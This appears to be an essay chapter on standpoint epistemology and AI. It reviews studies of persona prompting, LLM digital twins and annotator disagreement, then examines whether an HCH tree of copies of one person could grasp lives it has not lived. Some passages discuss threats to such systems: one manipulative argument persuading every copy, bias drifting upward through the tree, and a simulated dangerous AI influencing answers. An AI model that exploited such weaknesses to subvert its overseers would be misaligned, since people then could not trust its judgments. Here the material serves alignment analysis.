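Persona prompting means telling a model to answer as a member of some social group. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked whether a model prompted this way sounds like members of the group or like outsiders pretending to be members.

One study recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, the researchers compared 100 answers from members, 100 from outsiders imitating members, and 100 from each of four models, including the summer 2023 version of GPT-4. One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Others asked about political issues, or whether a message was toxic.

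Wang and colleagues compared the answers using software that turns each one into a list of numbers, placing answers with similar meanings close together. For each of the model's answers, they found the nearest answer by a group member and the nearest by an imitator. If the imitators' answers were reliably closer, they counted the model as misportraying the group. They also used five other measures, such as how many words the answers shared. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each question.

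On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitators in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 16 for non-binary people. One model's answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, included an apology for being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". A sighted person might think of that, but few blind people's views on immigration depend on seeing the border.

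The worst result was for White people, at 23 of 24, so subordinated groups weren't the only ones the models misportrayed. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn about a group mostly from text that names it, and outsiders write much of that text. White Americans, for example, rarely mention that they are White. Another result supports this explanation. When the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of "Black man", the models' answers often moved closer to what Black respondents had written, apparently because the models had learned more from Black writers than the label brought out.

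The models also gave less varied answers than real members of the groups did. Across 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to use only three of the five points on a rating scale. Answers generated for non-binary people often included complaints that others ignored their pronouns, as though all non-binary people used the same ones, but one real respondent used both "he" and "they". Making GPT-4's output more random didn't solve the problem, because the model started producing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's.

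Wang and colleagues found little misportrayal when the task was to rate a message, but they used only a handful. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used 7,210 texts that people had rated for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy to test 23 models whose weights anyone can download. When given no persona, the models generally gave ratings closest to those of White and college-educated raters.

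One of the texts was an angry comment about men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Told to answer as a woman, a large Llama model gave an 84 percent probability to "not offensive at all". Of the four women who had rated the comment, two chose that answer, one chose the middle of the scale and one chose "very offensive". Occhipinti and colleagues scored such mismatches by how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the scale to match the people's ratings. If D is the probability moved times the number of steps it moves, the score on a five-point scale is

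1 − D/4,

so a perfect match scores 1. The Llama model scored 0.67 as a woman and 0.91 as a man.

Many of the personas relied on stereotypes. The table shows how offensive each group found the texts compared with all raters, and how much the matching persona changed the ratings of models trained to follow instructions. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Group | Group's real difference from all raters | Change in the models' ratings |
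|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and produced a false one for women. On offensiveness, telling a model to answer as a Black person made it match Black raters worse than giving it no persona. Larger models didn't benefit more from personas than smaller ones. But models trained only to predict text, without later training to follow instructions, improved for every group when given a persona. The later training therefore seems to cause the problem, and a human template wouldn't have gone through that training.

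These models are small by current standards, and newer ones contain quite a lot of information about how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, after seeing a few examples, got the direction of differences between groups right 83 and 81 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. Predicting whether older or younger people will support a policy more is easier than predicting by how much, though. Models may also fail to use the information they have. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found that replacing the whole demographic identity in an ordinary prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2 percent of their error, and that race had the weakest effect. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026), personas that matched the raters also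 made very little difference overall, and they were most harmful for older African Americans.

### When a model beats a member of the group

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, report results much more favorable to the models. They used 120 online comments, and for each one at least 50 members of a group, such as women, had said whether they found it toxic. Other people and several models then estimated what percentage of the group would find it toxic. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, it was about as accurate as averaging three to five women's own verdicts.

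The comparison with women's own verdicts sounds more damaging to the epistemic advantage thesis than it is. Suppose 60 percent of women find a comment toxic. One woman can only answer yes or no, which as an estimate of the percentage means 100 or 0. The average squared error of her answer is

0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

With four women, the expected squared error falls to 0.24/4 = 0.06. A model that is off by 25 percentage points has a squared error of 0.0625, so it does about as well as the four women. None of this means that the women misunderstood the comment or their own reactions to it.

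The comparison with people's estimates is fairer, because the people and the models answered the same question. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would object, and the best models were less biased. Elsabeth might understand her own anger about the doors very well and still misjudge how many other wheelchair users share it.

Amin and colleagues also compared how well men and women predicted each other. People were less accurate when predicting the other sex, and women's accuracy fell more than men's. This counts slightly against Hester's suggestion that subordinated people get more practice at imagining other lives, though judging online comments is a narrow test of it.

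The models did worse as groups became more specific or less common. Most were also worse than people at recognizing which comments non-binary people and men would judge differently. Amin and colleagues attribute the models' success to their steadiness and broad training, not to anything like lived experience, and warn that this success may not extend to moral questions.

They also found that turning on the models' reasoning modes often made estimates for non-binary people less accurate. This may be because the models, in their written reasoning, started by estimating how many people would object, then drifted into deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. Careful human reasoners could make the same mistake. If Janie's copies divide up the question of how much the waiting bothers Elsabeth, one of them may end up deciding whether two minutes counts as a long wait.

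Studies of language about disability have also had mixed results. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 200 social media comments aimed at disabled people and found that AI models rated them less toxic than disabled people did. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had GPT-4o and disabled people mark ableist language in short stories, explain the problem and suggest corrections. Other disabled people agreed equally with both and preferred the AI's versions, though they valued the emotional depth of the human ones.

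This is good evidence that a model can explain ableism in a way disabled readers accept. But the human annotators had instructions to write in an objective tone, without saying "I" or giving personal examples, which ruled out much of what experience might have added. The stories also came from GPT-4o itself. In one, a blind character makes coffee and feels "a sense of accomplishment". A third of the participants thought this sentence was ableist, so anyone who wanted to match disabled readers' judgments would first have to decide which readers to follow.

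### Imitating a person after a two-hour interview

If researchers tell a language model only that someone is a 40-year-old Black woman, it has to infer everything else about her. They can instead give it her own account of her life. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life story and their views on society. The researchers then gave a language model the transcript and had it answer survey questions as that person would.

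People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so Park and colleagues gave participants the same survey again two weeks later. Suppose Janie answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of her answers the second time. A simulation that matches 68 of her first answers matches 85 percent as many as her second set of answers did. The first version of the study, in 2024, reported 85 percent on this measure for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* still cited that figure two years later.

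Park and colleagues revised the study in November 2026 using Claude Opus 5.5. The last column of this table divides each score by 79.5 percent, which is how consistent people were with themselves.

| Basis for the answers | Matched the person's answer | Compared with the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
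| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The first row shows that a program giving everyone the most common answer would get 75 percent, which makes 85 percent look less impressive. Demographics added almost nothing to that 75 percent. Interviews helped much more, just as couples in the perspective-taking experiments learned more by asking each other than by imagining each other's day.

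Even when a model as recent as Opus 5.5 simulated people from their demographics, its answers varied only 70 percent as much as real people's. The simulated answers also matched those of a model that knew nothing about the person more often than they matched the person's own. With interviews and survey answers, the variation rose to 87 percent, and the simulations agreed with the person more often than with the uninformed model. The older GPT-4o showed little of this narrowing when it worked from demographics, so newer models aren't necessarily better in this respect.

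Some of the interviews' success came from simple inference. The transcripts stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and the model could infer the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The interviews didn't help predict whether people would share with or trust a stranger in games with real money. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show what people say they value without showing how they act when they have something to lose.

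Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulated people, or "digital twins", from real people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the twins' answers with those the same people gave in 19 new studies on less familiar subjects, such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. Accuracy was 1 for a perfect match and fell as the twin's answer moved away from the person's. The twins scored 0.748, models given only demographics scored 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. Most of the work used GPT-4.1, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do much better.

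The twins were somewhat better at ranking people, such as predicting who would be more willing to share an article. The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, compared with about 0.15 for demographics alone. Twins of richer and better-educated people were more accurate. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, combining interviews and survey answers narrowed these gaps.

The two studies' results probably differ partly because many of the answers Park's model had to predict were close to subjects people had already talked about, while Peng's participants faced new situations. If so, a model that had interviewed Elsabeth might predict her views on ramps fairly well but still be wrong about how she'd react to Janie's offer of a paid door opener.

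In all these scores, the person's own answer counts as correct. A perfect twin of Janie would therefore say the building seems fine, and a perfect twin of Elsabeth would say it isn't accessible. A college with accurate twins of every student would know who objects and how strongly. That is useful evidence, but the college would still have to work out who was right.

### The people who rate a model's answers

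Developers also train models on the judgments of real people, whom they pay to say which answers are fair, polite or harmful. They often combine these ratings by majority vote or averaging, which leaves out who disagreed and why.

Raters' social positions affect their ratings, but usually not by much on average. In the data Occhipinti and colleagues used, Black raters rated texts as more offensive than raters as a whole did, by about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale, and women and men hardly differed. Occhipinti and colleagues also cite evidence that a rater's past ratings or values predict new ratings better than demographic labels do. A developer who recorded only each rater's race and sex would miss most of the reasons raters disagreed.

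In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) therefore asked raters to explain how their position affected each judgment. Thirty online workers first described their ethnicity, gender and abilities, and how these had affected their lives. Then they rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. They highlighted the passages that mattered to them, marked which parts of their identity were relevant and explained why. Five also gave interviews.

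Some people drew on their experience, while others imagined being in someone else's place. One man said he had never faced discrimination when applying for jobs but could easily picture how upsetting it would be. Several recognized gaps in their knowledge. A Black woman who didn't have a disability wrote, "I tend to overlook those needs." Knowing this could prompt her to ask somebody, but she can't learn from it alone what she has overlooked.

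People sometimes noticed more when they reflected. One woman first called the job advertisement very fair, but later noticed that it required native English speakers, which could exclude bilingual people who speak English perfectly. She needed no new information to notice this, just as Janie's copy needed none to think of the stairs.

Raters also drew on different parts of their identity for different texts. The woman who said she overlooked disability mentioned her gender when judging the job advertisement and her ethnicity when judging the beauty product. A persona with one fixed identity can't easily reproduce this. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that fixed identities are one cause of flattening, and that adding detail to personas won't remove this cause.

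The study wasn't designed to show whether reflection makes judgments more accurate, and it had no comparison group or independent standard of fairness. Two women reacted in opposite ways to the beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness". One felt good because she was unhappy with her skin, and the other took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. Their explanations make the disagreement easier to understand, but a developer would still have to decide what the model should learn from it. Some people also found it painful to revisit old memories during the reflection, and others wrote only a word or two.

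Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that developers often discard knowledge when they average out disagreement. Suppose five people rate a post containing a phrase that only one of them recognizes as a slur. The other four outvote that rater, and the model learns that the post is harmless. They base their argument partly on standpoint theory, including the achievement thesis. They warn that hiring more raters from that rater's group won't necessarily help, because membership doesn't guarantee a standpoint. They recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups instead.

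That advice seems unnecessary for the slur, since anyone who has had it shouted at them will probably recognize it. It makes more sense for another of their examples, "Strong Black Woman". The phrase sounds like praise, and many Black women may take it that way, but it can also be a harmful stereotype. Noticing that takes more than belonging to the group. But a developer who consults only advocacy groups has already decided whose interpretation to trust, which is what worries Bright about calling a standpoint an achievement.

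Developers also have to decide how many raters from each group to include. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga distinguish a panel that mirrors the population from one that gives extra places to people whom powerful groups have excluded. If one student in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a panel of 100 that mirrors the student body will have one wheelchair user. Even if the college gave wheelchair users 20 places, the other 80 members could outvote them.

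Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore care as much about how raters work together as about who they are. Raters usually work alone and give only a verdict. Fazelpour and Fleisher want them to give reasons and, where possible, to respond to one another. If the rater who recognized the slur has to explain it, the other four can look up where the phrase comes from and change their ratings. They may also discover that she has made a mistake. Fazelpour and Fleisher think such exchanges matter for factual questions too. For example, one evaluator may know of another dataset that would let someone identify the people in a supposedly anonymous one.

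## What a tree of copies could and could not take in

The four raters in Fazelpour and Fleisher's example can learn from the fifth because she knows something they don't. Janie's copies can give one another reasons too, but every reason comes from somebody with the same past as the listener. Nobody has run an HCH tree, so we have to infer what one would do from experiments on couples, students and language models. The tree's purpose also matters.

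### What counts as failure

Suppose people use the tree to find out what is right, and it concludes that the college owes Elsabeth an apology but no door buttons. If the college does owe her the buttons, the tree has given a wrong answer, as a thermometer can give a wrong reading. The tree may have lacked a fact, or it may have had all the facts and given one too little weight.

Christiano's phrase "a human's enlightened judgment" can also be read to mean that the tree's answer defines what Janie values. On this reading the tree can't be wrong about her values, just as the metal bar that once defined the meter couldn't be the wrong length, so a critic has to argue that the definition is bad. The natural test is to imagine Janie using a wheelchair at the college for four years and then reading her tree's answer. If she says that she'd had no idea, and that she no longer accepts the answer,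 it's hard to see why anyone should call it her enlightened judgment.

Some failures of this kind are simple. Janie already thinks a college should treat its students as equals. If no copy thinks of the buttons and her tree approves a building that doesn't treat them as equals, the tree has made a mistake about how to get what she already wants. It is harder to decide how much weight she should give to Elsabeth's dependence on strangers when the same money could pay for scholarships. Four years in a wheelchair might show Janie something she had missed, but they might also change her without showing her anything.

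Philosophers drawn to idealization have worried about this themselves, because people often endorse whatever has changed them. A year in the army might convince Janie that loyalty matters more than anything, and a year in a monastery might convince her that it hardly matters. She could look back on either as the time when she finally understood. The order of her experiences might matter too. Four years in a wheelchair and then ten years managing the college's budget may leave her with different priorities than the same experiences in reverse order. The experiments on bullying and unemployment suggest a further complication, which is that people who have got through a hardship can become less patient with others struggling with it.

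We could tighten the test by counting a change of mind only if the later Janie can point to something the earlier Janie would already have recognized as important. Elsabeth's objection to the paid door opener passes, because Janie saw at once why it mattered. This standard excludes anything a person can't appreciate until she has experienced it, and L. A. Paul thinks some experiences teach things of this kind. In those cases, Janie has to decide whether to trust a later self whose reasons she can't yet follow, and defining "ideal" more precisely won't settle the question.

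HCH idealizes Janie by giving her more time and more assistants, but no new experience. Someone who defines her values this way has already chosen the judgment of a Janie who has thought for three million years over that of a Janie who has spent four years waiting at doors.

### One mind, many times over

Critics within AI alignment have called HCH a psychological monoculture. A single weakness can affect the whole tree of copies, much as one disease can destroy a field planted with a single variety of potato. If Janie does something terrible on one day in a million, the other copies will probably notice and put it right, but a clever argument that can persuade her to do something terrible can persuade all of them. Researchers who hope to build systems like HCH regard this as one of the main problems they have to solve.

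The argument could be an innocent one. Suppose the dean attaches a memo to the question saying that fairness means spending the same amount on every student's access to the building. Janie finds this convincing, and so do the copy she asks to check it and a second copy who reviews the first one's check. Elsabeth would probably point out that the college has already spent a lot of money on stairs, which she can't use, and that nobody counted it as spending on access for the students who can climb them.

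Developers could look for such arguments before relying on the tree. Ten testers working full time, each asking Janie a new question every thirty seconds, would ask more than two million in a year. But the testers have to recognize bad answers. If they all walk to work, they may well mark Janie's answer to the dean's memo as correct.

A slight bias can also grow as messages travel through the tree. Suppose that each copy who sums up a report from below makes the complaint sound 10 percent less serious, out of a decent wish to be moderate. After ten levels, the top Janie hears a complaint with

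0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

of its original force, though no copy did anything that would look odd to the others. If Janie knew that she tended to do this, her copies could correct for it, but they would need somebody else's judgment to find out how much to correct. The critics suspect that longer exchanges would drift toward exaggerated versions of ordinary human weaknesses.

They also doubt that a person can easily escape an unproductive frame of mind by consulting people who share it. If Janie happens to be impatient with complaints on the day she is copied, every copy starts out impatient with them too. She can ask some of the copies to argue against her, but she will read their arguments impatiently. So the tree's answers to moral and philosophical questions may depend a good deal on luck.

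Defenders of imitation reply that this argument proves too much. If a faithful imitation of some researchers would get a problem wrong, the researchers would have got it wrong too, so the tree is no worse than the people it copies. This is a good reply if we compare the tree with Janie thinking alone. But in an ordinary decade Janie may share an elevator with Elsabeth, break a leg, and look after a father who can no longer manage the stairs, while in the tree's three million years no stranger ever contradicts her.

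### What Ramanujan knew

Alignment researchers have debated a similar problem about skill, asking whether HCH could know everything that Srinivasa Ramanujan knew. Ramanujan was a largely self-taught Indian mathematician who wrote down thousands of results, most of them without proofs. In a well-known story, a friend read him a puzzle from a magazine. A man lives on a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The house numbers lower than his add up to the same total as those higher than his. Which house is his?

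If there are n houses and he lives at number x, the condition comes to

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

A tree of Janies could solve this without any talent by assigning one copy to each of the 451 possible street lengths and having each check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a square number, where n is the number of houses. Only the copy assigned 288 houses would report success, and the man lives at number 204.

Ramanujan immediately dictated a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that covered streets of every length. The continued fraction for √2 works. Cutting it off at different points gives fractions close to √2, such as 577/408. Half of 408 is 204, and half of 576, which is one less than 577, is 288. When his friend asked how he had done it, Ramanujan said he knew at once that the answer must be a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came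 to him.

The tree can solve the puzzle without Ramanujan's intuition, because it can search for far longer than he did and check what it finds. It's much less clear how far searching would get the copies with his deeper results, because they would have to search among ideas, and no list of those exists. But if somebody gave them one of his formulas, they could at least try to prove it.

Moral judgments mostly lack such a check. If Elsabeth can tell at a glance that a remark was degrading, the copies can't confirm it by calculation. They can only compare her judgment with their own sense of what is degrading, which may be worse than hers. Ramanujan's case therefore gives some reason to think the copies could learn facts that follow from other facts, but very little reason to think they could learn how to weigh those facts.

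Researchers have also tried to define what it would mean for a tree to know everything that a rival knows. Let X be some unknown quantity, such as the number of minutes a wheelchair user typically waits at Elsabeth's door. Let t be the tree's estimate and e be Elsabeth's. In a simplified version of the definition, the tree dominates Elsabeth in the eyes of some observer if

E[X | t, e] = t.

The left side is the observer's best estimate after hearing the tree's estimate and Elsabeth's. If it equals t, the observer thinks Elsabeth adds nothing to what the tree has already taken into account. If the tree's estimate were one minute and Elsabeth's were six, most people who heard both would settle on an estimate well above one minute, so they wouldn't think the tree dominates her.

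The definition depends heavily on the observer. Someone who believes that Elsabeth always exaggerates would stay at one minute. Janie herself would probably trust Elsabeth about the minutes, but she might think Elsabeth is too upset to judge how much they matter, and stay with her own tree on that question. In Janie's view, the tree would then dominate Elsabeth on the question where it is most likely to be missing something. The definition also assumes that X has a correct value. If the tree's answer settles Janie's values, there is no correct weight for the tree to miss.

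The researchers call a system universal if it dominates every computation it is given to examine. Elsabeth isn't a computation the tree has been given. If somebody scanned her brain and gave the tree the scan, a universal tree would have to extract everything she knows from it, including lived knowledge she can't put into words. But nobody has shown that any tree of people would be universal, even in principle.

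Some measures meant to protect a tree from manipulation could make this worse. In some designs, each copy sees only a small piece of the question, so that no copy reads a whole manipulative argument. The designers accept that the tree will lose some abilities. For example, a person who learned French by ear can't translate a sentence that she never sees whole. A copy who only ever reads "How annoying is it to wait two minutes for a door?" has no chance to think about four years of it. If Walter and Mossner are right that people who have lived with harassment recognize it as a whole, this design could take that ability away even from a tree whose template had it.

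### Books and letters

The easiest remedy is to attach more material to the question, such as every published memoir, complaint and court case about disability. The copies could read far more of it than any living person could, and compare the accounts. Much of what Dror's activist Jane knows would then be available to them, surely including something about door buttons.

The copies would still have to decide how to treat what they read. In *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, Tilton and Toole distinguish deferring to someone's testimony from giving it special weight. A person who defers accepts a judgment on the speaker's assurance and stops inquiring. People defer harmlessly to climate scientists, because they could learn the science themselves if they had the time. Tilton and Toole object to habitually deferring to marginalized people's testimony about oppression,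 because the habit keeps outsiders from learning to judge such matters well.

Tilton and Toole discuss a case from Pearlman and Williams, in which a non-binary person tells a listener who isn't non-binary that marking all-gender bathrooms with mermaids or aliens is harmful. If the listener simply agrees, and a colleague later asks him what's wrong with a mermaid, he can only say that somebody told him so. He is also unlikely to notice anything wrong when a staff survey offers "male", "female" and "unicorn". Tilton and Toole would rather he took the claim seriously, asked himself why the speaker believes it, and pursued the question. They think he should do this especially when the claim surprises him, because it may then challenge something he ought to doubt.

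A tree would be very good at part of this. Its copies never run out of time to ask why, and a hundred of them could each work on a different explanation. But they can't ask the person who knows the answer. Suppose a letter from Elsabeth says that she hates it when strangers open doors for her. The copies can think of ten possible reasons, but they can't find out which is hers unless she gives it in the letter or in something else they have, and they may pick the one Janie would have had.

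Someone also has to choose the material. People who publish memoirs tend to have had some education and some free time, so the collection may include few wheelchair users who had neither. If each copy thinks for only a day, as in cousin_it's version, she can read only a small part of the collection. She gets the rest from summaries by other copies of Janie, who may leave out a page about doors because they don't see why it matters.

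### More people in the tree

One reply to critics who raised the monoculture problem was that HCH isn't limited to a single template. A system could imitate several people, or a whole research community whose members write to one another on a forum. If Elsabeth were one of the templates, copies of Janie could check their guesses with copies of Elsabeth and learn that they were wrong. This remedy has the most evidence behind it, since asking worked much better than imagining for the couples, and a copy of Elsabeth can answer questions.

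It would be a lot of work for Elsabeth. If one copy in a thousand in cousin_it's tree were hers, her copies would spend more than a million days there, or about 3,000 years, and might use much of that time explaining wheelchairs to Janie. Tilton and Toole cite Nora Berenstain's term "epistemic exploitation" when discussing a similar burden on living people, whom others expect to do all the work of getting such questions right. Each copy would bear the burden for at most a day, but Elsabeth would have to agree on behalf of all of them, and she might reasonably refuse.

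Elsabeth's copies would also need some influence. If a copy of Janie is at the top and consults Elsabeth only when she thinks of it, she can ignore Elsabeth as easily as Dan ignored Maya. Putting copies of Elsabeth at every level would help, and so would letting them send up objections that no copy of Janie could edit.

It's less clear which other people to add. A forum of alignment researchers would bring in many temperaments but might include nobody who uses a wheelchair. No small group could cover every kind of life. If people's positions differed in only ten yes-or-no ways, there would be 1,024 combinations, and twelve templates would cover at most twelve of them. Some of what people learn in one position carries over to others, so the gaps matter less than this suggests, but Walter and Mossner give reasons to doubt that people can simply add such experiences together.

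Safety, however, is a reason to include fewer people. The researcher who proposed imitating a whole community warned against simulating the entire world, because the simulation might contain people building a dangerous AI, which could then influence the answers. Anyone who takes that risk seriously will want a small group of people chosen for their caution about AI, and such a group is unlikely to be very varied.

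The copies could instead consult people outside the tree, as when Janie telephones the real Elsabeth. The limit on what a closed tree can learn would then no longer apply. But Elsabeth lives at normal speed. If one copy in a million called her for half an hour, she would spend about 14 full-time weeks on the phone. So the copies would have to save their calls for questions where she is likely to make a difference.

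In one proposal for imitation systems, the system asks a real person only when it can't reliably predict the answer, because explanations that fit everything it has seen so far give different predictions of what the person would say. The longer it runs, the less often it needs to ask. But the real person in this proposal is the template, Janie. If the system confidently and correctly predicts that Janie will say "things seem fine," it has no reason to ask anyone, even though it would need to ask Elsabeth in exactly the cases where Janie sees no need to.

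A fixed rule would work better than Janie's sense of her own ignorance, because it wouldn't depend on a copy suspecting that she has missed something. The college could require a call whenever a decision affects people whose lives differ from the template's in some obvious way, and add a few calls at random to catch differences nobody thought of. Calls would also cost much less than building copies of Elsabeth, and would let her change her mind from one year to the next.

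### A wiser template

Christiano's hopes depended on a template who was "suitably prudent and wise", so the problem may be Janie. A humbler person might have known that she tends to overlook what disabled people need. In a closed tree, knowing this wouldn't tell her what she had overlooked, but it could improve her answer. A tree that answers "I can't tell how much this matters to the students concerned, so ask them" helps the college more than one that confidently gives a wrong answer. Such humility may be the most valuable kind of wisdom a template could bring, and it doesn't require having lived any particular life.

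Elsabeth would be a better template for questions about the building, but she may never have worked a night shift or worried about being deported. Someone like the lawyer Thomas, who has worked both as a woman and as a man, could compare the two positions from memory. But the colostomy ratings suggest that such memories aren't entirely reliable.

Whoever picks the template also has to recognize wisdom, and people tend to see it in those who agree with them. A lottery would avoid relying on the picker's judgment, but it might select Janie. A panel of ethics professors would have a great deal of practice in moral argument, but their working lives have mostly been rather alike.

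### Giving copies other lives

The most ambitious remedy is to let copies live the lives the template didn't. A copy of Janie would wake up on a simulated campus, use a wheelchair there for four years and then answer the question. If the simulation were good enough, she would have the experience Paul says nothing else can replace. She would also have time to adapt, unlike the students in blindfolds.

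But a simulation is only as accurate as the information behind it. If its designers had only Janie's memories, simulated strangers would turn up within a minute to open the door, because Janie expects them to. The designers would need records of real waits and real conversations. They might need less information about feelings, because if they could simulate a body and a building accurately, the copy would find out for herself how sore her shoulders get.

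If the copies are conscious, as exact copies of a person presumably would be, their suffering would be real. Four years of waiting at doors may be acceptable if it leads to a fairer building. But to learn what torture or slavery is like, a copy would have to be tortured or enslaved, and it's hard to believe that a tree meant to improve our moral judgment should begin that way. Janie could consent before the copying, but if Paul is right, she wouldn't know what she was agreeing to.

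Telling the copy that she is in a simulation would make consent easier but weaken the lesson, because someone who knows she will walk again in four years isn't in Elsabeth's position. If she isn't told, she can't ask to stop. The simulated people around her raise another problem. If the dean who refuses to fix the door has a mind, the designers have created somebody to treat her badly. If he has no mind, she may be right to feel, when she finds out, that nobody ever wronged her.

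Even if all this went well, the copy who had lived the other life could send only text back up the tree. The Janie who asked the question would read something like "It was much worse than I expected, and here is why." Like Dror's activist, she would then be someone who has heard from a witness. Text can carry arguments, figures and descriptions, but not four years of habits and reactions. Each further level would pass on a shorter account of those years.

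Janie would at least have better testimony about another life than anyone has had. Unlike the nurse who has to interpret a patient's nine out of ten, she knows how she uses the word "humiliating", and she knows that the copy who wrote the report began with exactly her beliefs. So she should find it harder to dismiss her copy as oversensitive, although she might still wonder whether four bad years had distorted her copy's judgment.

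Replacing the Janie at the top with the copy who has lived the other life could avoid the loss. But most moral questions concern more than one kind of life. A single Janie would need 200 years to spend four years in each of fifty positions, and by the end she might remember little of the first few. She might also have changed so much that the original Janie wouldn't recognize her values. If the tree is supposed to define Janie's values, the original Janie would again have to decide whether to trust a later self whose reasons she can't follow.

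### Who gets a say

Coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, avoids choosing a template by starting from all of humanity. Roughly, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agree. That starting point includes Elsabeth and everyone else whom a search for wise templates might miss.

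Miller (2022), in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?*, doubts that an AI could serve everyone at once. He asks whom a household robot should obey in a family with two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease. If five people who love one another disagree, eight billion will disagree more. Someone replied by asking whether everyone's values should count equally, including small children's, or whether people who have thought longer about ethics deserve more trust. Trusting those people more would bring back the problem of choosing who is wise.

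Starting from everyone doesn't guarantee that everyone's knowledge gets used. If the AI counted people's present opinions, the few who have thought about door buttons would lose, as Elsabeth did in a vote of 101. If it first worked out what Janie would think after learning what Elsabeth knows, the vote might go the other way. So much depends on what "knew more" includes. An extrapolated Janie who has learned every fact about wheelchairs may still not know what it is like to depend on one, and it isn't obvious whether the procedure would give her that knowledge.

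Another reader suggested that an AI could learn a default set of human values from all the world's constitutions, laws and regulations. Miller liked the idea and added that people should be very suspicious of any supposed consensus that isn't already part of human traditions. A standpoint theorist would worry about who wrote the laws. An AI that learned its values from the laws and regulations of Carmita Wood's time would probably have agreed with the office that refused her unemployment benefits.

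AI companies already face a smaller version of the question. In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Valentine (2026) interviews the philosopher Amanda Askell, who leads the Anthropic team that shapes the character of its AI model, Claude. Askell is the primary author of Claude's "constitution", which describes who the model should be and how it should act. Nobody built Claude to copy her, so she isn't a template in Christiano's sense. But a few people have unusual influence over how Claude judges moral questions, so it's natural to ask what they have and haven't lived through.

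In February 2026, Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, responded to a *Wall Street Journal* profile of Askell by writing, "Those without children lack a stake in the future." Askell answered that this depends on how much someone cares about people in general compared with their own family. She said she intended to have children but already felt a strong personal stake in the future because she cares about people thriving, whether or not they are related to her. Musk replied that she couldn't understand his point until she had a child, any more than someone who had never been in love could understand love. Singal (2026), in *Elon Musk, Standpoint Epistemologist*, and The Blaze's *Trump fired Anthropic for being 'leftwing nut jobs'* (2026) both report the exchange. According to dev.ua's *Those who don't have children lack interest in the future* (2026), Askell also said that caring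 for one's own children can bring a new and very deep sense of connection to the future, and that she understands why people want to convey it.

Singal considers this the same move that progressives had long made online when they demanded that others defer to whoever was more marginalized. He finds it defensible that members of some marginalized groups have easier access to certain kinds of knowledge, but objects to concluding that their views on complicated questions are beyond dispute. Musk's argument does resemble the progressive one. Tilton and Toole give the example of the comedian Trevor Noah, who said of a senator's opposition to abortion that men know nothing about what it's like to be women, and so have no right to dictate to them. Musk's version differs because parents aren't a subordinated group. He relied on the idea that experience is necessary for understanding, without any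 of the reasons standpoint theorists give for thinking that subordination in particular helps people understand.

Musk conflated a claim about motive with a claim about understanding. Having a child surely gives many people a stronger reason to care about the year 2100, but Askell's concern for strangers is also a reason to care about it. The claim about understanding is more plausible, since having a first child is one of Paul's examples. But a parent who knows what it is to love a child doesn't thereby know how an AI should answer a stranger's question about a will. That love may also make some parents partial, just as a judge may be partial if he wants the law to suit his daughter.

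If lacking an important experience disqualified people from this work, nobody could do it. A parent of six may not know what it's like to grow old without children and depend on other people's children. A more workable requirement is that someone with the relevant experience can influence the result, so a team without parents or wheelchair users should talk to some.

It also matters who is in that conversation. Tilton and Toole recount how a journalist called Helen, who isn't Black, offered to hand over a story to Olúfémi Táíwò, a philosophy professor, because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò objects that such deference amplifies the people who are already in the room, who are usually the most advantaged members of their group. A developer who wants a disabled template will probably start with people she knows, and may find a wheelchair user with a doctorate and a good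 salary. That person will know about inaccessible doors but may know much less about living on a disability benefit that the government could cut.

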